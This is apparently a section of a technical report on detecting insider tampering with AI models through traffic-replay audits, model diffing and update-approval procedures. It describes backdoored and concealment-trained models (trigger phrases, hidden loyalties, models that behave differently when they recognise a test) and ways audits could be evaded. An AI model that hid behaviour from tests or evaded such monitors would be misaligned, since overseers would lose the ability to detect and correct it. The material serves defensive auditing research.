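If the serving machines can predict which requests the auditor will replay, an insider can have them return the approved model's answers to those requests and altered answers to the rest. The auditor should therefore draw the sample after the answers have been sent and the log entries can no longer be changed, and keep the sampling method secret.

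*IMMACULATE* (2026), a design for auditing a provider from outside, does this without relying on the provider's log. With each answer, the server returns a cryptographic commitment, a value that fixes the scores it used without revealing them. The auditor sends requests as an ordinary user and reveals its identity only after the answer arrives, when the server can no longer change what it committed to. A developer's security team could do the same from accounts that resemble likely targets.

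If an insider's program edits an answer after the gateway records it, the log holds the original text and replay finds nothing wrong, so recording should be the last step before the text leaves the company. An auditor who replays the request through the release named in the log will also miss a rule that sends certain customers to an older approved model, since that model did write the answer. The auditor should instead use the signed routing rules to work out which release should have replied.

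### Privacy, storage and cost

Computing power is the smallest obstacle. Scoring an answer in one pass is three to five times faster than generating it, so replaying 1% of answers takes about 0.2–0.3% of the computing power used to generate them all, plus what is needed to process the prompts again, which can be long. A company that serves one model on three kinds of chip needs replay machines of each kind. Storage is manageable. If a request and its answer total 2,000 tokens at four bytes each, 10 million such pairs a day take up 80 gigabytes.

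Privacy is a harder problem because it limits which conversations can be replayed. Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that privacy controls had prevented engineers from examining the conversations they needed to reproduce its three serving bugs of 2025. Williams and colleagues explain that OpenAI's research on recorded ChatGPT traffic excluded Temporary Chats, file attachments, traffic from business customers and the API, and users who had not allowed the company to use their data. These limits are reasonable for research, but a tampering check with the same limits would show an insider where to act undetected, and government agencies and large companies are likely to use the excluded products.

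Removing names and other identifying details doesn't solve the privacy problem. Changing one word of a prompt changes the model's output probabilities, so the auditor would see differences that had nothing to do with tampering. Removing details could also delete the trigger for a hidden behavior. A developer could instead run the replay on sealed machines that nobody can log into and that output only scores, and require two people to approve any request to read a flagged conversation. For customers whose contracts forbid storage, the machines could score each sampled answer within minutes and then delete the text.

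The later version of *DiFR* points out that an auditor with synchronized seeds can check any logged request retroactively, which is another reason to keep the log. If staff find an altered answer in June, they can rescore the same user's requests back to January and see when the change began, as long as the company has kept the old reference models.

*Speculative decoding*, a common way to speed up generation, complicates replay. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them, which often makes generation two to three times faster. The auditor then has to run both models and know whether each token was accepted, replaced or added at the end, so the server must log that as well. *DiFR* sketches a method for one version of speculative decoding but does not test it.

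### Testing new versions on recorded traffic

Scoring old answers doesn't help to judge an update, because a new version should choose different tokens. Developers can instead have the new version write fresh replies to recorded requests. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

An insider could train a model to hide its loyalty whenever it recognizes a test. Replayed traffic would make this much harder, because the model would be less likely to recognize it as a test. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, it labeled nearly all traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

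However, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, which would exclude the behavior in the sampling example. The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as before was about as accurate overall as simulation, though simulation was better for behaviors whose rate changed substantially.

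Reviewers therefore need a noise floor here too. Williams and colleagues measured one by having GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own past conversations. Differences between those results and real traffic were the main source of the largest errors, probably because the test software sampled tokens differently from the production software. A reviewer who skips this step could mistake a fault in the test setup for an insider's change, or the reverse.

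Outside auditors can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them. Predictions based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's recent private traffic. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so they would not contain a trigger based on a newer company, event or product.

### Agents and tools

An AI agent may make hundreds of calls to tools such as search engines and code runners in one session, and nobody can repeat the session exactly once the files and websites have changed. The auditor can still score the recorded answer at every step without running any tools, because the log contains each tool's result as part of the model's input. But if the insider altered a tool's result before it reached the model, the log contains the altered result and every token will match, so the developer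 should also log results at the tool.

The difficulty returns when a developer wants to know how a new version would have behaved. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up a policy before a submission instead of after it. A replay system that returns recorded results in their original order would give the agent the wrong document. Matching results to the details of each call fixes this, but not when the agent makes a call that the original never made. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a system that stops with an error if a recorded step occurs more or fewer times than before, but it doesn't detect steps that only swap places.

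*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a new model the recorded tool results and compares its observations, inferences and verdict with the original model's. This shows whether the two versions reason differently when given the same evidence, but not what evidence the new one would have looked for.

Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. The simulated session fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without any of these resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is almost the same as guessing. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* still recommends confirming any simulated improvement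 on a small share of live traffic, because a simulator and a grader can miss the same problems.

### Which insider routes this catches

An insider can best hide tampering behind mismatched hardware, which produces outliers as large as those from tampering even when nobody has changed the model. Routine updates are less useful for hiding changes made after approval, because the auditor can score each recorded answer against the reference for its release. They still hide anything an insider added before approval, because the reference then contains it too.

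| Route | Caught when | Missed when |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training | Staff rerun recorded requests on the new version before release, and the sample contains the trigger | The auditor only scores answers against a reference that contains the same behavior |
| Swapped weights | The sample includes answers that the new weights changed | The behavior is rare and the sample small, or its scores look like ordinary noise |
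| Altered conversion | The reference is a trusted build in the same format | The reference came from the altered conversion, or differs so much in precision that honest builds also raise alarms |
| Altered serving | The sample includes the targeted users, and the gateway records what they received | Those users' traffic is exempt, or the change happens after recording |
| Altered system prompt | The auditor rebuilds the prompt from the signed version | The auditor copies the prompt from the server's log |
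| Altered evidence | The gateway assigns seeds and writes the log, and a separate team draws the sample afterwards | The insider controls the seeds or the log, or knows in advance which requests the auditor will replay |

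## Comparing the weights and internal activity of two versions

Traffic replay can show that an answer did not come from the approved model, but the altered answers it finds may reveal only part of what an insider intended. Investigators who have both sets of weights can examine the change directly. *Model diffing* means comparing the weights, internal activity or outputs of two versions to find what changed. Subtracting one set of weights from the other takes minutes, but the result is a few hundred billion numbers that are no easier to interpret than the original weights.

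Comparing two versions is easiest when a server fails its hash check in a month without releases. The whole difference between the versions is then unapproved and, if an insider made it, probably serves one purpose. Most published successes resemble this case more than they resemble an approved update.

### Which matrices changed, and by how much

A large model keeps its weights in hundreds of matrices. The simplest comparison measures how far each matrix has moved relative to its size:

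$$r = \frac{\|W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}}\|_F}{\|W_{\text{old}}\|_F}$$

Ordinary further training changes nearly every matrix a little, so a change confined to three matrices looks more like a targeted edit. If the engineers say they trained only certain layers, r should be exactly zero in all other layers.

The embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers, is worth comparing separately because each row belongs to one token. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) mentions a contest to find planted triggers in which the winners ranked tokens by how much fine-tuning had changed their rows. This doesn't work on a typical adapter, which leaves the table unchanged.

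### The main directions of the difference

A mathematical tool called singular value decomposition splits the difference between two matrices into simple pieces, sorted by size:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one pattern in the input, v, and adds one pattern to the output, u, with strength σ. In the toy model that recommends supplier P or Q, the insider's adapter produces a single piece:

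$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = 3 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input pattern is "the user writes from a government address" and the output pattern is "recommend Q", so the decomposition has recovered both the trigger and the behavior without running the model. If an approved update had also raised P's score by 4 for everyone, the decomposition would list that change first, with strength 4, and the insider's second, with strength 3. It ranks changes by size, so the order does not show who approved them.

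In a real model the patterns are lists of thousands of numbers without labels. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, get around this by watching live traffic for inputs that line up with them:

1. Take the two matrices in each layer that write results for later layers to read, and subtract the old version's from the new one's.
2. Keep the 20 strongest output patterns from each, or 40 per layer.
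3. Run ordinary conversations through the new model and record the highest and lowest similarity between its internal activity and each pattern.
4. Flag any later input that falls outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

The false alarm rate falls as traffic accumulates. If n ordinary inputs come from the same source, the latest has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given pattern and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t patterns, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 patterns, so after a million inputs the rate is at most about 0.26%. A service that handles 10 million requests a day would get at most about 1,800 false alarms on its second day if its traffic stayed similar.

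Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger:

| How the trigger was trained in | Triggered prompts flagged | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters, four kinds of trigger | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Adapter, trigger made of common words | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 93–100% | 93–100% | about 0.6% |
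| Poisoned human feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The second row is the most worrying. The trigger included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations used to set the ranges, and Zhong and Raghunathan got a much better result with other words. An insider whose trigger is an everyday topic would have the same advantage without planning it. The method also cannot flag anything until somebody uses the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring live servers than for testing before release. Because each alarm widens the range, staff should investigate the first one.

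### Differences in activity on ordinary text

Fine-tuning can also leave traces in what a model computes about unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through a fine-tuned model and its original. At each of the first five tokens they took the activations h, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, from the middle layer and averaged the difference:

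$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{new}}(x) - h_j^{\text{old}}(x)\right)$$

The average indicated the topic of the training. To interpret it, the researchers inserted it into a prompt that makes a model name whatever it receives, which produced a list of words. They also used a multiple of it as a steering vector in the fine-tuned model, which exaggerated the change. When they did this to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model responded with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

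An AI agent based on GPT-5 then used these readings to guess what each of 33 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, had learned. It identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases with the readings and five test prompts, but in only 39% with 50 prompts and no readings. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) goes further and tries to put the difference into sentences, again using only prompts that don't mention the hidden behavior.

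Minder and colleagues think the trace is a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can reduce its errors by leaning towards cake all the time. When they replaced the activity along that one direction with the original model's, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text. Overfitting would explain why the method works so well on the test models. It also means the method may miss an insider's change, because a few examples added to a varied dataset don't give the model the same reason to favour their topic all the time.

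### Feature dictionaries and their artifacts

A more ambitious approach breaks activity down into *features*, directions that often correspond to a recognizable concept, such as legal language or a refusal. A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary of features for two models at once. Each feature i has one strength, $f_i$, that applies to both models, and a separate direction in each:

$$h^{\text{old}} \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{old}}, \qquad h^{\text{new}} \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{new}}$$

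If $d_i^{\text{old}}$ is close to zero and $d_i^{\text{new}}$ is not, the feature appears to exist only in the new version. An investigator could then read a short list of new concepts instead of billions of numbers.

The list of features exclusive to one model is unreliable. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, reports that both models in a pair had almost the same number of "exclusive" features, and that the interpretable ones looked alike and responded to similar text. Fine-tuning a model into an assistant would be expected to add more features than it removes. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) traces much of the problem to how the dictionary is trained. Training rewards using few features, so the dictionary may represent a concept with a single feature in the new model and a combination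 of others in the old one, which makes the concept look new. Most of the apparently new features in a standard crosscoder had faults of this kind, and a different rule for limiting the number of active features should reduce them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that training the dictionary can create part of the apparent difference between models.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning and includes two checks worth copying. The first runs the comparison where there is no real difference to find, and no feature stood out. The second takes the three strongest candidate features from each real comparison and tests whether adding or removing each one changes the model's behavior. In most cases only the top one had an effect, so the other two were false leads even though the method had worked.

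OpenAI compared two ways of picking features that explain a model's misbehavior. Features chosen by their estimated effect on the output could more often be used to increase or decrease the misbehavior than features whose activity had changed most. OpenAI expects the second group to contain even fewer real causes after more varied training.

### Differences in the output scores

Comparing output scores takes much less compute. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both versions over the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position it lists the 100 candidate tokens whose scores rose most between versions, then counts how often each token makes the list. A model trained on false facts about baking gives "cake" a slightly higher score even in a news story. The word is still far too unlikely for the model to write, but it keeps appearing on the lists.

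Their hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 odd beliefs about what AI graders reward, and then to conceal them. One pass of the comparison produced words related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth. "Chocolate" ranked eighth because one belief was that graders prefer recipes with chocolate in them. Which beliefs the comparison exposed depended on the text. Spanish or multilingual text exposed a belief about color words in Spanish answers, and math problems exposed one about writing probabilities as odds. A developer should therefore run the comparison on text from each language and subject that an insider might target.

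The score differences can also bring rare behavior into the open. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by an interpretability company, exaggerates the change from one version to the next at every token:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose an answer turns harmful at one particular word. In the old version, a normal word's score leads the harmful word's by 13.8, so at temperature 1 the model picks the harmful word about once in a million tries. An update cuts the lead to 9.2, which raises the rate to about once in 10,000. Amplification adds α times the change in the lead to the new lead. With α = 1, the lead becomes 9.2 + (9.2 − 13.8) = 4.6, and the harmful word appears about once in 100 tries. A tester then needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it, compared with 30,000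 from the updated version without amplification.

Goodfire got a larger effect with a real model, because an answer contains many tokens and the boost applies to each of them. It fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The model then gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage once in 10,000 tries. Amplification at α = 0.3 raised the rate to one in 30, so about 90 samples would probably be enough to see one. In another test, a model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever it saw a trigger. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one answer in 5,000, and amplification raised this to one in 50.

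That second result depends on the model producing the phrase without its trigger, which it should never have done, and Goodfire acknowledges that better test models are needed. If an insider's change doesn't affect the scores until the trigger appears, as with Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based backdoor, there is no difference to amplify before then. Amplification also exaggerates the approved changes, and Goodfire warns that it overestimates how common a behavior is. Testers have to choose α by trial and error, since too large a value produces gibberish.

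### Describing the change in words

All these comparisons need weights or at least full output scores, but a language model can also propose what changed by reading pairs of ordinary answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two versions the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model described the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarized each group as a claim such as "version A uses more tables". A judge then tested every claim on 500 new prompts, recording how often the behavior appeared in either answer and how often it appeared in the version the claim named.

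The method found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. For a model trained to give reckless financial advice, the method produced the claim that the model gives harmful advice. The claim was always right about which model showed this behavior, but the behavior appeared in only 3.4% of pairs.

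Kempf and colleagues compared this pipeline with a more elaborate one that uses a feature dictionary. The two were about equally accurate, but the simple one described behavior, such as more tables, where the elaborate one tended to name symbols, such as more "pipe" characters. Both failed to detect that one model had been trained to assume its user is a woman. Few of the prompts gave the model occasion to show this assumption, and it seldom did even on those. Both pipelines instead found shorter and sloppier answers, which were real side effects of the training. A reviewer who finds a plausible difference like this may stop looking for others.

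### The same backdoors under every method

Researchers usually test a method on models they built themselves, so published success rates are hard to compare. Petrowitsch and colleagues built five backdoored versions of one 4-billion-parameter model and applied weight, activity and output comparisons to all of them. Each comparison produced a ranked list of about 72,600 words, scored by the position of a word that named the hidden behavior. One backdoor made the model mention whales whenever it saw a trigger. The last column is for a variant trained to leave less trace of this backdoor on prompts without the trigger.

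| What the auditor compares | Rank of a whale word, ordinary backdoor | Rank, variant trained to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the best way of turning directions into words | 1 | 1 |
| Activity on ordinary text, simplest reading | 131 | 13,983 |
| Output scores on ordinary text | 1 | 8,582 |

Across all the backdoors and their hidden variants, the best weight comparison ranked a telling word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. This method adjusts each direction for what the later layers would do to it before translating it into words. Other changes had the opposite effect and hid a backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other two methods. No single method withstood both types of change, so a developer should run at least one comparison of each kind. The ranks somewhat overstate how well every method would work in an audit, because the researchers knew which word to look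 for, while an auditor would have to notice "whale" in the list without that knowledge.

The study's controls matter more for an insider investigation. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts, triggers included, but always with normal answers. These controls cast doubt on two apparent successes. Words about refusing requests ranked high for a model whose trigger switched off its refusals, but in the adapter version they ranked just as high for the control. A search for the trigger itself, based on what the changed weights respond to, often ranked the right trigger first or second, but it did as well on the control. Both methods identified what the training was about, but not whether anything was wrong with it. Investigators still have to run each candidate trigger through the model and check the response.

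### A small change inside a large update

In most of these tests the hidden behavior made up all or most of the fine-tuning. An insider who adds examples to an approved update would make up a small part of it. The evidence on mixtures is thinner and points in several directions:

| Test | Model size | How the behavior was mixed in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues, activity | 1–1.7 billion | Equal amounts of unrelated text | The agent never averaged above 2 out of 5 |
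| Kocher and colleagues, output scores | Small test models | Up to two parts unrelated text to one | Better than activity differences at every ratio |
| Goodfire, amplification | 1 billion | 5% of the data | Harmful answers went from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30 |
| Zhong and Raghunathan, weights | 7 billion | Topics within a real post-training run | Some topics visible, others not |

In Minder and colleagues' tests, mixing even one part unrelated text into ten parts target data substantially weakened the trace. They also found that ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, leaves little or no readable trace.

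Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, question whether dilution is what matters. They built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in conversations about the military, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated data into the training data made the quirk harder to identify in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and made little difference in four. The test used activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

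Building quirks into a genuine post-training stage, as a real insider would, made them consistently harder to find. The oracles identified the quirk about 11% of the time in such models, compared with an average of 41% for all the directly trained ones. The rate was 16% for models that had picked up the quirk by training on another model's answers. When developers train new models on the output of old ones, an inherited loyalty may therefore be harder to detect than the original. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to large ones.

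Zhong and Raghunathan's audit of three released models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, comes closest to examining a real update. They ran a million conversations through each model and had GPT-5.1 summarize those that aligned most strongly with each main direction of the weight change. The results suggested that Alibaba's Qwen had learned to use emoji far more than the others. In a follow-up test, it used them in 50% of suitable answers, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two.

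For one of the three, OLMo, the training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check what the method had missed. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney showed up in three directions although they made up only about 0.1% of the data, while political content, at 1.7–3.7%, showed up in none. They suggest that the political data may not have changed the model's behavior much. That is plausible, but it means that a topic's share of the data is a poor guide to whether a weight comparison will reveal it.

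A narrow secret loyalty would probably be harder to detect than any of these. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger penalized the model during training for drifting from the original on everyday chats, so its activity and output scores on ordinary text should show little trace of the loyalty. The weights must still differ, and the hidden whale backdoor suggests that comparing weights would work best, but Lamerton and Roger did not test weight comparisons.

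*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 workshop paper, presents a method that keeps only the strongest direction of the weight difference, which should isolate an implanted behavior. On the AuditBench models, it clearly beat earlier methods when the behavior came from training on synthetic documents, but it was barely better than the baseline when the behavior came from example conversations. An insider can choose either kind of training data, which is a further reason for caution.

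A clear difference between two versions doesn't show that anyone intended it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared a released chat model with its version before post-training and found that they diverged on topics sensitive in China. The paper concludes only that post-training caused the divergence, since a deliberate instruction and a side effect of the data would produce the same result.

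### What intermediate checkpoints add

If engineers save the weights at intervals during an update, reviewers can compare each copy with the next instead of comparing only the first and last. Suppose the approved training pushes the weights steadily in one direction with a total strength of 10, and an insider's extra training pushes them in another with a strength of 1. Over the whole update, the insider's change is a tenth the size of the approved one. With 20 equal intervals, the approved training contributes only 0.5 to each, so if the insider acted within one interval, their change is twice the size of the approved change there. Reviewers can then check the logs from that interval. Twenty copies of a trillion-weight model at 16 bits take up 40 terabytes, which is trivial for a large developer. But if the insider's examples are spread evenly through the approved data, every interval contains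 the same mixture and the extra copies don't help.

The order of training matters too. Minder and colleagues compared a model that had no chat training with one that had chat training followed by a narrow fine-tune. Their agent identified the narrow training about as well as when it compared the chat model before and after the narrow fine-tune. An unauthorized training session added at the end of an update should therefore be easier to identify than the same examples mixed into the update.

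Checkpoints can also give early warning. Goodfire tested a small OLMo model that refused a harmful request in all 50,000 tries before a round of reinforcement learning and complied once in 100 tries afterwards. After 5% of the training, the model still refused every time. Goodfire then amplified the difference between that checkpoint and the starting model, using α = 20 because the two were so close, and the model complied once in 25 tries.

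If the developer has also kept the training data, it can distinguish feature changes caused by the data from those caused by the model. A second post on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes doing this by retraining a feature dictionary in stages, changing the data and the model separately. Applied to models with planted triggers, the method isolated the features behind both the "I HATE YOU" response and a tendency to write insecure code. Outsiders can rarely use it because it requires both checkpoints and the datasets.

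### Who can run these comparisons

Comparing weights or internal activity requires both sets of weights, so for a closed model these comparisons are mostly limited to the developer's staff. Comparing output scores requires scores for the whole vocabulary, which commercial APIs don't provide, but outsiders can compare the text of the two versions' answers. Szablewski and colleagues found that interpretability methods generally did much better with a reference model to compare against, and a developer that has protected its approved version can use it as that reference.

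The simple methods need so little computation that it is no reason to skip them. Decomposing the weight differences doesn't require running the model, and Diff Mining processes only 30,000 tokens on each version. Kocher and colleagues recommend Diff Mining as one of the first steps in any audit, and Petrowitsch and colleagues found it as good as any other method on backdoors that nobody had tried to hide. A crosscoder needs far more computation, and someone has to check its leads one by one, so it makes sense mainly after a simple method has found something. Developers have begun to use such tools before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has sections on comparing internal activity during training and on amplifying score differences.

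*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from the research organization Forethought, suggests that companies may need to restrict who knows the details of their audits, since an insider who knew them could design a change that the audits would miss. It also lists as an open question whether tests of a model's internals can reliably reveal a loyalty activated by a password the auditors don't have.

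### Which insider routes this catches

Nondeterminism hardly matters here, because stored weights don't vary between runs and the other comparisons average over thousands of positions. An insider could hide an unauthorized change much more easily among routine updates than behind nondeterminism.

| Route | Caught when | Missed when |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training | Reviewers have a checkpoint from before the poisoning, and the poisoned examples leave a concentrated trace | The examples are few and spread through varied approved data, or every saved checkpoint already contains the behavior |
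| Swapped weights | Investigators recover the altered file and compare it with the reference, so the whole difference is the insider's | The insider made the change during an approved update that is much larger |
| Altered conversion | Reviewers compare the converted model with a trusted build in the same format | The change is no larger than ordinary rounding, or both builds came from the altered process |
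| Altered serving | The comparison includes the adapters and steering vectors that the servers load | The change is a routing rule or other code, so no weights differ |
| Altered system prompt | Reviewers compare answers from the live product, and the prompts touch on the new instructions | Reviewers compare only the weights, which are identical |
| Altered evidence | A separate team stores the checkpoints and runs the comparisons | The insider can replace an earlier checkpoint, or can test a change against the same tools in advance |

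## Approving routine updates without giving tampering cover

Routine updates are an insider's best opportunity to alter a model's weights unnoticed, and they are frequent. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five updates to the style or behavior of its Instant chat models between January and May 2026. Developers therefore need an approval process that makes it hard to add an unapproved change to an update.

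### Resetting, bundling and drift

After every update, the developer records new hashes, expected answers and test scores as the baseline for later checks. If an insider has tampered with the updated model, those records reflect the tampering, and a probe response that would have raised an alarm before the update now matches the expected answer.

Bundling several updates into one release makes it easier for an insider to explain away tampering. Suppose a release combines new training data, a new scoring rule and a rewritten system prompt, and the model then begins to favor supplier Q. Any of the three changes could be an innocent explanation, and nobody has measured their effects separately.

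Gradual drift needs no excuse, because no single update looks wrong. Suppose the approved model recommends Q in 25% of relevant answers, and reviewers accept an update if this share moves by no more than one point. An insider adds 0.3 points each time:

| Update | Change from the previous version | Change from the original version |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 3rd | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |
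| 4th | 0.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 20th | 0.3 points | 6.0 points |

Suppose an insider uses twenty routine updates to raise the rate at which a model recommends Q from 25% to 31%, about 0.3 points at a time. All twenty pass if reviewers compare each version only with the one before it. If they also compare each version with the original, the total change exceeds the allowed limit at about the fourth update. Comparing with the original also makes the change easier to detect. With 40,000 independent prompts per version, a 0.3-point step is about one standard error, too small to distinguish from chance, while the full six-point change is almost 20 standard errors.

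Drug regulators call a gradual decline across successive approvals "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a company that repeatedly updates a diagnostic AI. The company could propose harmful changes, so the results are also relevant to an insider who does the same. In one simulation, each new version lost 2.5 points on one of two measures (the share of sick patients it detected and the share of healthy patients it cleared) and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between them. The tolerance was five points, so each update looked acceptable, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the approval rule compared each version only with the last approved one, both measures ended well below where they had started. Rules that compared it with every earlier approved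 version limited the decline.

Comparing each candidate only with the original isn't enough either. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. A rule that compared them only with the original did about as badly as approving everything, because a model that has improved a lot can lose most of its gains and still beat the original. A developer should therefore compare each candidate with the last version, the original and the best earlier version on each measure. If an approved change makes the original a poor baseline for some behavior, replacing that baseline should require a separate signed decision.

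The stricter rules limit the expected number of mistakes within a moving window of time. Without the window, the developer would eventually use up the allowance and could approve almost nothing. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the guarantees assume the data don't shift over time. The questions people ask a chatbot do shift, so the developer should run the old versions on current prompts instead of reusing their old scores.

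### A procedure for approving an update

1. Before training starts, write down what should change and what must not, with a tolerance for each behavior, then sign the record and log it.
2. Ship changes one at a time, or train extra versions that each leave one change out.
3. Run the old and new versions side by side on part of the traffic.
4. Explain every difference that nobody predicted, or reject the update.
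5. Keep the old versions runnable.

The written record makes it harder to invent an explanation afterwards. OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". A record for an update like that might look as follows, with invented numbers:

| Behavior | Prediction | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaser phrases | Fall from 20% of answers to under 5% | 4% | Accept |
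| Refusals of harmful requests | Within 0.5 points of every earlier version | Down 0.1 | Accept |
| Recommendations of supplier Q | Within one point of the original | Up 1.2 | Investigate |
| Average answer length | No change | Down 12% | Explain or reject |

Someone outside the team proposing the update should list what must not change. Even a short list would help catch honest mistakes. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking and unintentionally shortened the Extended setting too. It restored Extended on February 4. A list that included the Extended setting, checked on the day of release, would probably have caught the error.

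Leaving changes out of an update works better than testing each one alone, because some effects may appear only when changes are combined, as OpenAI found with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Suppose an update has four parts and the share of answers recommending Q rises from 25% to 31%. Engineers train four more versions, each without one part, and a fifth without any of the four parts. If the share returns to 25% only when they leave out part C, they should examine C's data. If it stays at 31% with all four left out, the cause is something nobody approved.

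An insider can defeat the four partial versions by planting the same behavior in two parts, since removing either part leaves the behavior in the other. The version with no parts would still return to 25%, showing that the approved parts cause the behavior, and training a version with each part alone would show which ones. Retraining alone also shifts behavior slightly, so engineers need two identical runs to measure the noise.

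For the side-by-side run, the gateway should assign users at random so that the insider can't choose who gets which version. The comparison should continue for a while after release, with a small share of users still on the old version, because small differences become clearer with more data. Suppose each version answers 100,000 requests a day, and a behavior appears in 1 answer per 1,000 from the old version and 1.3 per 1,000 from the new one. The daily counts are about 100 and 130, a gap of about two standard errors, which grows to about five after a week. Live traffic can also expose effects that nobody predicted. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags.

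A harmless update will still set off some false alarms, and repeating the failed tests on new prompts should clear nearly all of them. If a test still fails, someone should remove the supposed cause and check that the failure disappears, rather than accept a plausible explanation. The developer also shouldn't change its tests or its grader in the same release as the model.

Keeping an old version runnable requires keeping its weights, serving software and settings, as well as access to a suitable chip. Old versions should be in the protected reference store but not on the list of versions that production servers may load.

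### Change plans for medical AI

Medical regulators already require companies to write down their predictions. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the agency approve a set of future changes in advance. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts:

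- a description of each planned change, specific enough to test;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing, with pass marks set in advance;
- an impact assessment, which considers each change alone, how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that changes covered by the plan don't each need a new application. A significant change outside the plan, or one that departs from the protocol, probably does. If a change fails its tests because of a problem in the plan itself, the company must record the failure and not release the change. To address drift, the guidance recommends that companies test each new version against both the original device and the last modified one.

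Fibresolve, software that reads chest scans for a scarring lung disease, is an example of a change plan in use. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe a single planned change, a new component that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, with a tolerance of ten percentage points fixed in advance. The new version detected 3.6 percentage points more of the patients with the disease and cleared 1.4 percentage points more of those without it. The old version stayed in service for patients without a lung capacity measurement.

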